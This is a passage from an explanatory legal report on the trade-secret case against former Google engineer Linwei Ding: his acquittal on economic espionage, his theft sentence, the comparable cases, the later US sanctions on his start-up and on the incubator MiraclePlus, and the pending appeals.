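Chhabria also objected that prosecutors had not argued to the jury that the download was a theft, although the jury had heard about it. Economic espionage includes every act of theft that § 1831 describes, so a conviction based on Ding's conduct in December would require proof that he stole trade secrets that month. Chhabria told prosecutors they were unlikely to change his mind.

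Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, called the issue "super simple". He said prosecutors could have told jurors that, at the time of the download, Ding intended to benefit China. They could have fixed the omission "with a few sentences", he said, but could not change their case after the fact.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Chiarella v. United States* in 1980. A printer worked out from confidential documents which companies were about to receive takeover bids, and bought their shares. The government defended his conviction partly with a theory that the trial judge had not put to the jury. The court refused to consider that theory because a defendant has a right to have a jury decide the accusation he faced. In Ding's case, the indictment adds to the difficulty because all seven espionage counts end on or about 17 April 2023, nearly eight months before the download.

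### The rulings of June

Four days before the second hearing, Chhabria had rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors removed prospective jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. That claim could have overturned the whole verdict, including the theft convictions.

In a federal trial, each side can remove a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. But the Supreme Court held in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) that prosecutors may not remove jurors because of their race. If the defence points to signs that they did, prosecutors must give a reason other than race for each removal, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. A defendant who proves discrimination receives a new trial, even if the evidence against him is strong.

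Chhabria found that prosecutors had given credible, race-neutral reasons for removing the jurors in question, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). The challenge to jury selection was one of two motions to overturn the verdict, according to Eslinger's *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (2026). The judge had said in 2025 that he suspected prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved another country, so he was not inclined to dismiss concerns about bias. But a prosecution can be selective even if its lawyers choose the jury fairly. Appeals courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings about why lawyers removed jurors, because the judge saw the lawyers explain themselves.

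On 29 June, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial on those counts, and postponed his decision on the espionage counts. MLex quoted him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. That finding went well beyond what Rule 29 required, since a verdict can stand even if the judge finds the evidence unconvincing.

The judge found that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding intended to benefit Zhisuan, although the company was unnamed for most of that time. Ding had a job offer from Rongshu by June 2022 and was discussing an AI supercomputer with Yuan by February 2023, so jurors could find that he was copying for a business without working backwards from the events of the autumn. They had no comparable evidence from the time for a government customer. Prosecutors could ask why jurors may infer an early plan to help a future company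 but not its future customers, and this difference in the evidence is an answer.

### The acquittal of 20 August

Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts because no rational jury could have found that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In the passage that MLex quoted, Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence "merely suggested" that by September to December 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

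That last phrase points to a weakness in the prosecution's case besides timing. A person can want the government's money without wanting to help the government. Even if the December download counted as a crime, prosecutors would have to show that Ding intended or knew that the crime would benefit a state body.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The description matters because prosecutors argued that Ding followed a single plan for 19 months, from the first upload to the download. A well-organised thief might copy documents one year for a state partner he planned to approach the next. But Ding changed companies and failed to win over several investors, and there is no record that he opened the notes after uploading them. This fits better with someone who made up his plans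 as he went along.

Adams and Brown (2026) similarly wrote in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. Incompetence is not in itself a defence, because a hopeless plan to supply a foreign ministry could still be economic espionage if the thief had that plan when he took the secrets.

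Some reports overstated what prosecutors had to prove. The Next Web wrote that prosecutors had never proved Ding "was working for China", and Law360's summary referred to intentional collusion with the Chinese government. Neither is an element of the crime, as Chhabria held in the 2025 ruling reported by Courthouse News. Ding could have been guilty without speaking to any official if he had copied the files intending to benefit a state university.

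Ding's lawyer welcomed the decision, while the Justice Department had no immediate comment for Reuters. The Next Web called the timing awkward for the department, which had been presenting the theft of AI secrets as a national security issue. It described what remained as a "serious but ordinary" theft case.

### Where an appeals court could differ

ABC News has reported that the Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions. The Ninth Circuit applies the Rule 29 test afresh, without deferring to the judge's finding that no reasonable jury could have convicted, although The Next Web described the standard for such an appeal as demanding because of that finding.

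Prosecutors can use some of Chhabria's remarks on appeal. When he said it was "very hard for me" to infer what Ding had intended in April, he was describing his own difficulty, but the test is what a jury could infer. However, he gave the correct test in the same exchange and said that no reasonable juror could reach the prosecution's conclusion beyond a reasonable doubt. An appeals court is unlikely to reverse him over a phrase if it agrees with him about the evidence.

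The appeal judges could draw a different inference about spring 2023. They might see the second batch of uploads, the fundraising and the later approaches to state bodies as one continuous effort, and decide that a jury could reasonably date the whole plan from the beginning. This is probably the government's best argument because it concerns conduct within the charged dates and, if Boome was right about the trial, the jury heard it. From what is publicly known of the evidence, though, Chhabria's reading is more convincing. It takes account of why Ding might have changed direction after April, and prosecutors have not pointed to a message or document from the charged period that mentions a state customer.

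The judges could also disagree about what counts as a benefit. A university that buys a better computing service gains from the purchase, even if the seller cares only about the money. Chhabria let the espionage counts go to trial partly because Zhisuan planned to provide services to public bodies. When he later referred to making money "off" the government, he gave less weight to what those bodies would receive. A panel could therefore find that Ding expected to benefit them as well as himself. But that would not be enough to restore the verdict unless the panel also found that he expected this when he stole the files.

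The statute's wording gives prosecutors some support on the December download. Section 1831 lists downloading and uploading among the acts it forbids, and separately forbids possessing a secret that one knows to be stolen. The list makes no exception for someone who already has another copy. Read literally, the statute could cover both the download and the months Ding kept the files. Chhabria may have been wrong to doubt that moving stolen files to another device can be a crime.

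Even if an appeals court agreed with the government about the meaning of "downloads", it could still refuse to restore the convictions because of the end date in the indictment and the judge's finding about what prosecutors told the jury.

### How prosecutors tried to prove foreign benefit in earlier cases

Prosecutors in the Northern District of California, where Ding stood trial, had much better evidence against Walter Liew, a California engineer involved in the theft of DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Sidley Austin's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes the superseding indictment, which alleged that Chinese officials made the process a development priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Liew to obtain it. The indictment also alleged that he recruited DuPont employees to steal the secrets and that, between 1998 and 2011, he signed contracts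 worth about $28 million to supply the technology to the Pangang Group, a state-owned enterprise, and its subsidiaries.

A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and the court sentenced him to 15 years. His case did not raise the question of intent that defeated Ding's prosecution. According to the indictment, a state-owned customer was paying Liew for the secrets, so his use of them showed whom he intended to benefit. Ding had no such contract when he copied Google's documents, and prosecutors had no evidence that he later gave any of them to a state body.

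In 2012 the Justice Department also charged Pangang and three subsidiaries. This was its first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the Economic Espionage Act. The companies argued for years that prosecutors had not properly served them with a summons, and then that they were immune as part of a foreign state. The Ninth Circuit rejected their immunity claims in 2021 and 2025.

Their trial began on 7 July 2026. The department dropped the case on 13 July, a few days into what Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* described as a monthlong trial. The dismissal was with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again. They gave no reason for dropping the case. Sidley's lawyers suggested that the charges had been very hard to prove because the conduct took place across borders and decades ago. The jury never decided whether the companies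 had intended to benefit the Chinese government, so the case does not show that such a charge must fail against a state-owned company.

In 2021 the Ninth Circuit contrasted two definitions of a foreign state's instrumentality. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which decides when foreign states are immune in US courts, the state must directly own a majority of the company. The definition in § 1831 is broader and requires only substantial control or sponsorship by the government. A theft on behalf of a company can therefore be economic espionage even if the company is too far removed from the Chinese state to claim immunity. Several of the organisations Ding approached in 2023 could plausibly meet the broader definition, but the main problem for prosecutors was that he approached them after the charged thefts.

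Judge Edward Davila found Hao Zhang guilty after a four-day trial without a jury, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Convicted Of Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, and Conspiracy*. Between 2010 and 2015, Zhang conspired to steal and did steal trade secrets from two companies, including the technology supplier Avago, to benefit an instrumentality of the Chinese government.

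A conspiracy generally continues until its members achieve their purpose or abandon it, so a single offence can cover years of planning and contacts. Prosecutors did not charge Ding with conspiracy, which would have required evidence that he had agreed with someone else to steal the documents. Yuan's messages show that he knew of Google's internal website, but not that he agreed to the copying.

An attempt at economic espionage can be a crime even if the foreign government receives nothing, so Ding's failure to deliver anything would not have prevented a conviction if prosecutors had proved the necessary intent. According to the Department of Justice's *Fiber laser expert convicted by a federal jury of economic espionage*, a jury convicted Ji Wang, a fibre-laser expert in New York state, on all five counts against him, including economic espionage and attempted economic espionage. Two of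 the five counts were for attempts.

### The sentence of 1 September

Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, during which he must follow conditions set by the court.

Accounts differ on the restitution and the fine. Miller reported nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, while Business Today reported more than $189,000 and a $25,000 fine. Other accounts put the restitution at about $198,000. The discrepancies look like typing errors, since $189,000 and $198,000 differ only by two swapped digits and the fines differ by one zero.

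Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They calculated a range of zero to six months under the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but do not have to follow. In theft cases, the range depends heavily on the loss the defendant caused or intended, whichever is greater. A first offender who caused and intended no loss starts at zero to six months. A loss of more than $550,000 would raise that to 33 to 41 months before other adjustments.

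The defence argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show that Ding intended to cause any. It cited Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. The lawyers said this showed the weakness of the government's "intended-loss theory", which relied on the harm prosecutors said Ding had meant to cause, not just on what had happened to Google.

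It is hard to say what Google lost, since it kept its documents and no competing product is known to have come from them. But Ding intended to build a company on a promise to replicate Google's platform, and if he had succeeded, it could have taken business from Google. Being bad at carrying out this plan did not make it harmless. The harm is still hard to value in dollars, especially when the judge thinks the business had little chance.

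Chhabria's sentence was about four times as long as the one the defence requested, and Ding would serve it in prison instead of at home. The restitution order also went against the defence. Restitution can cover some of what a victim spends on helping a criminal investigation, so the order does not necessarily mean that Chhabria put a value on the stolen technology. A figure below $200,000 seems more likely to reflect those costs than the value of a system that took Google more than ten years to develop.

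Ding's sentence is one day short of a year, which may help him avoid deportation, because US immigration law treats a theft offence as an "aggravated felony", usually leading to removal, if the sentence is at least one year. Ding is a Chinese national, so this could explain the unusual term, though it is unclear whether it was Chhabria's reason. But federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year, so Ding could spend more time in prison than someone sentenced to a year and a day.

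### How the sentence compares

Chenguang Gong, an engineer from San Jose, received 46 months for theft of trade secrets, nearly four times Ding's sentence. The Department of Justice said he had transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area. The files concerned technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, tracking ballistic and hypersonic missiles, and helping US fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. The judge also fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution.

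Two other cases from the Northern District of California are closer to Ding's. Anthony Levandowski took confidential information about Google's self-driving cars, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Peter Kisang Kim took secrets from the chip company Broadcom before leaving for a start-up based in China, and he consulted them in his new job, according to the department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

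| Defendant | Subject of the stolen secrets | Conviction | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Google's AI data centres | Jury verdict on seven counts of theft | 12 months less one day |
| Gong | Missile detection and aircraft defence | Guilty plea to one count of theft | 46 months |
| Levandowski | Google's self-driving cars | Guilty plea to one of 33 counts | 18 months |
| Kim | Broadcom's technology | Guilty plea | 8 months |

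Ding received a much shorter sentence than Gong despite contesting every count, although judges usually give shorter sentences to defendants who plead guilty, as Gong did. Gong's conviction was also for theft under § 1832, so economic espionage does not explain the difference. But Gong took secrets developed for the US government to protect against nuclear attack and keep pilots alive, while Ding took commercial designs. Gong's case was also before a different judge in another federal district, in Los Angeles.

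Levandowski's 18-month sentence is a better benchmark than Gong's 46 months, since Levandowski also stole commercial technology from Google. His restitution of $756,499 was about four times Ding's. Kim used stolen secrets while working for a Chinese company, which prosecutors could not show Ding had done, yet Kim's sentence was shorter. Compared with these two men's sentences, Ding's was ordinary for an engineer who stole from his employer.

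## Sanctions on Ding's company and its investors, and the appeals

On 19 October 2026, seven weeks after Chhabria sentenced Ding, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which covers trade-secret theft whether or not anyone meant to help a foreign government, so Ding's acquittal of economic espionage in August did not prevent the sanctions.

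### What PAIPA covers

Senators Chris Van Hollen and Ben Sasse wrote the law to make theft more expensive for foreign companies. In a statement quoted by LexBlog, Van Hollen said the United States had to deter them "by imposing high costs".

The text, in GovInfo's *Title 50*, tells the president to report to Congress at least once a year on four groups of foreign people and organisations:

- those that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets from Americans;
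- those that gave significant financial, material or technological support for such theft, or supplied goods or services to support it or to benefit significantly from it;
- those that belong to, answer to or act for anyone in the first two groups;
- the chief executives and directors of foreign entities in the first two groups.

The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023, when the law took effect. It must also have materially contributed to, or be reasonably likely to result in, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

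PAIPA takes its definition of a trade secret from the criminal code but does not define "significant theft" or "benefited from". Significance could depend on the value of the secrets, the number of documents or what the thief did with them. A company that sells a product made from stolen designs has plainly benefited, but it is harder to say whether a company has benefited if it only sought money based on its founder's promise to copy someone else's system. The State Department makes that judgment itself, without a jury or proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

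The law also defines "knowingly" broadly, to include what a person should have known. The clause on support does not contain the word, so the government can sanction an investor that had no idea its money was going to a thief.

The president must impose at least five of twelve possible penalties on an organisation in one of the four groups. These include freezing its assets, restricting its access to American exports, loans or government contracts, and refusing visas to its executives. For an individual, the president must impose both an asset freeze and a visa ban. The president can waive the sanctions if that is in the national interest. The law expires in January 2030.

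The government cannot use PAIPA against Ding himself while he is in the United States, because the law counts anyone inside the country as a US person.

### The first use, against a Russian broker

The government did not use the law for three years. On 24 February 2026, the State Department used it to sanction Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian national; his company Matrix, which trades as Operation Zero; and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero deals in exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws.

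In *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, the law firm Foley interpreted this as a change of policy, with US authorities increasingly treating the theft of strategically important technology as a matter of national security and not only as a dispute between companies.

Operation Zero was an easy case for PAIPA because the State Department accused it of dealing in the stolen secrets themselves. The second use of the law, in October, was broader because it targeted an incubator that no one had accused of handling Google's documents.

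### The five designations

The grounds in the table come from IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The founding dates of the funds and their affiliate come from Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a blog post that copied the Treasury's listing.

| Entity | What it is | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | Ding's company | Knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft |
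| Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management | The company behind MiraclePlus | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
| Phase I fund | A MiraclePlus venture fund, set up in June 2020 | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |
| Phase II fund | A MiraclePlus venture fund, set up in October 2022 | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |
| Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center | A partnership set up in November 2019, which the Phase I fund wholly owns | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |

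The State Department cited only Ding's seven convictions for theft, which was correct after the acquittal. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described him as convicted of economic espionage. The department also called Google's technology "super intelligence", a term that usually means AI far more capable than people. Ding's documents, however, described the chips, network cards and software of a data centre.

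The sanctions can rest only on the documents Ding uploaded in 2023, because PAIPA did not yet exist when he uploaded the other 55 of the 105 trade-secret documents in the summer of 2022. About 50 documents on a leading company's AI hardware may well count as a significant theft, but the required threat to the country is harder to see. Chhabria had called the theft "feeble", and no product is known to have resulted from it. The State Department can answer that PAIPA also covers a theft that is only likely to cause such a threat, and that the technology was important to American competitiveness.

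The government chose five penalties, the legal minimum. The first freezes any property of the five entities that is in the United States or held by an American, and prohibits transactions with them other than imports of goods. Another caps loans from US financial institutions at $10 million in any 12 months. Two more block foreign-exchange dealings and bank transfers under US jurisdiction, and the last bars Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt. Taken literally, the first penalty makes most of the others redundant, since a bank barred from dealing with Zhisuan cannot lend it even an amount below the cap.

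A Treasury licence gives companies that already do business with MiraclePlus until 12:01 a.m. Eastern Time on 19 January 2027 to complete the transactions ordinarily needed to wind down their dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The licence covers MiraclePlus, the three related entities and certain companies in which they own a majority, but not Zhisuan.

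### Did MiraclePlus invest?

Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive and former chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded MiraclePlus. He ran the Chinese branch of the American start-up incubator Y Combinator and continued independently when Y Combinator left China in 2019.

MiraclePlus kept much of the American model. It buys a small stake in each start-up on standard terms, coaches the founders for three months and then presents them to investors at a Demo Day, where Ding pitched in 2023. It has backed more than 500 start-ups this way, according to *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a commentary by a pseudonymous legal writer on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

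The State Department said MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The next day, MiraclePlus said that it had not invested in Zhisuan, that the US government had not contacted it beforehand, and that it was trying to have the sanctions lifted, according to TMTPost's *奇绩创坛回应被美国制裁*.

Huxiu found an investment agreement dated 20 November 2023 in the court file. Under the agreement, the Phase II fund would pay 5.026 million yuan (about $700,000) for 7% of Zhisuan, which valued the company at about 72 million yuan ($10 million) a month after its registration. But China's public company register lists Ding as the only shareholder and shows no change since the company's registration on 17 October 2023.

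Both documents could be accurate if the two sides signed the agreement but never completed it. Google discovered Ding's uploads less than six weeks after the signing, and the FBI searched his house the following week, so MiraclePlus would have had good reason to withhold its money. No published bank record or statement from Ding confirms this explanation. Until one does, it is safest to say only that a MiraclePlus fund agreed to invest.

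The State Department cited the investment as the significant support that justified sanctioning MiraclePlus. Without the payment, the case for sanctions would rest on the coaching and the chance to present at Demo Day. Huxiu argued that a chance to present falls well short of significant support. But the law's reference to "goods or services" is broad enough to include an incubator's help, and the word "significant" does not clearly apply to services that support a theft.

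### Supporting a theft that was already over

Huxiu's stronger objection is that the investment was promised too late to have helped Ding copy the files. PAIPA penalises support for the theft itself, so backing a company whose founder once stole something is not enough. The copying Ding was charged with ended in April 2023, about four months before he joined MiraclePlus's programme and seven months before the investment agreement in November.

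Prosecutors had much the same problem with the espionage counts, but the State Department is less constrained. It could treat the December 2023 download as part of the theft, since no indictment limits it to April. It could also rely on the words "to benefit significantly from", which seem to cover someone who helps a thief profit afterwards. On that reading, the department would still have to show some connection between MiraclePlus's help and the stolen secrets. Ding's promise to replicate Google's platform suggests a connection, but it is weaker than evidence that Zhisuan was using the documents.

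The sanctions also do not establish that MiraclePlus took Google's files or knew that Ding had stolen them. At the trial, prosecutors portrayed MiraclePlus as one of the people he deceived. That portrayal is legally compatible with the sanctions, because PAIPA's support clause does not require knowledge, but it makes MiraclePlus an odd choice as the first investor sanctioned under the law.

On whether the investor should have known, Huxiu said that seed investors decide quickly and that founders are often unwilling to explain their core technology, which could itself be a trade secret. Both points are reasonable. But Ding was openly offering to reproduce Google's platform while he still worked there, without Google's knowledge. An investor could have asked for proof that he had left Google and had a right to use what he was offering, without examining any code.

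MiraclePlus was not a party to Ding's case, so it could not contest the evidence there. It can ask the government to remove it from the list or challenge the decision in a US court. Judges usually defer to the government on sanctions, though the disputed payment gives MiraclePlus a specific fact to contest.

### Lyons's complaint about investors

The designation of MiraclePlus partly addresses Lyons's complaint that investors in stolen technology go unpunished. PAIPA goes further in one respect than the criminal liability he proposed for these investors, which would have required proof that they knew of the theft.

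The sanctions may have only a modest effect on the investor, MiraclePlus. They cover its yuan funds but not its dollar funds, according to Huxiu, and a yuan fund probably keeps most of its assets in China, where an American freeze does not reach them. Lyons also wanted to cut offenders off from the American market, but PAIPA does not allow the government to restrict imports of goods. The sanctions therefore weaken his complaint that there are no penalties more than his complaint that the penalties are too small.

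The indirect effects could be larger. American investors in the dollar funds may decide to leave, and banks may refuse business that the sanctions do not forbid. Chinese start-ups can still lawfully accept yuan investment from MiraclePlus, but their American customers may be uneasy about having it as a shareholder. Huxiu reported that some American companies had earlier suspended work with Chinese partners over US limits on investment in China, even though those limits did not apply to the partners.

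A rule that punishes investors without proof that they knew of a theft gives them a reason to check where a founder's technology came from. But they could also take the easier option of avoiding all engineers returning from American companies, including those who took nothing.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" on 20 October and called the sanctions "egregious", ABC News reported. It urged the United States to correct its mistake and promised "necessary measures" without naming any. It also said China's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

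Nothing in Ding's case contradicts that claim about China's progress, since there is no evidence that his files contributed to any Chinese product. But the claim is irrelevant as a response to the sanctions, which concern what Ding took from Google and who supported him.

Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law could make the sanctions awkward to obey. It forbids organisations and individuals to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets those harmed sue in a Chinese court. An American bank's subsidiary in Shanghai might have to choose between breaking US law by keeping MiraclePlus as a customer and risking a lawsuit in China by dropping it.

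### The two appeals

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and according to MLex, Ding is appealing his conviction for theft. There were no reports of a ruling on either appeal by early December 2026. The Ninth Circuit often takes more than a year to decide a case.

Ding can challenge Chhabria's rulings against him on appeal, including those on the evidence of theft and the removal of jurors of Chinese descent.

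| Ninth Circuit's decision | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Upholds Chhabria on everything | Ding remains convicted of theft only, and his sentence stands |
| Reverses the acquittal | The espionage verdict returns and Ding faces a new sentence, unless Chhabria has provided for a new trial |
| Finds too little evidence of theft | Ding is acquitted of theft, and prosecutors cannot try him again for it |
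| Finds a serious legal error in the trial | Prosecutors can try him again for theft |

The exception in the second row comes from Rule 29, under which Chhabria acquitted Ding. A judge who sets aside a guilty verdict must also decide whether the defendant should get a new trial if an appeals court reverses the acquittal. It is unclear how Chhabria decided this for the espionage counts. If he conditionally granted a new trial, a government win on appeal would normally send those counts to a second jury instead of restoring the first jury's verdict.

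Restoring the verdict would raise Ding's maximum sentence, but he would be unlikely to receive a sentence close to it. Although the sentencing guidelines recommend more time for a theft meant to benefit a foreign government, a judge would still be sentencing him for the same copying, and Chhabria's first sentence was far below the maximum.

Some of Ding's arguments could defeat the government's appeal as well as the theft convictions. If the Ninth Circuit found that prosecutors had removed jurors because of their race, it would have to throw out the jury's entire verdict. If it found that none of the documents was a trade secret, the espionage counts would also fail, because both crimes require a trade secret. If an error affected only the theft counts, the government could still pursue its appeal.

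A victory for Ding would not automatically end the sanctions, because PAIPA requires the president to identify a theft but does not require a conviction. However, the State Department relied on the jury's verdict when it announced the designations, and without that verdict MiraclePlus would have a much better argument for removal.

It is unclear whether Ding is in prison. Bloomberg Government reported that the ruling that let him remain free after the verdict lasted only until sentencing. To stay free after that, Ding would generally have to show that his appeal raises a substantial question likely to bring a reversal, a new trial or a much shorter sentence. If he went to prison the day he was sentenced, he would finish his term around the end of August 2027, quite possibly before the Ninth Circuit rules.
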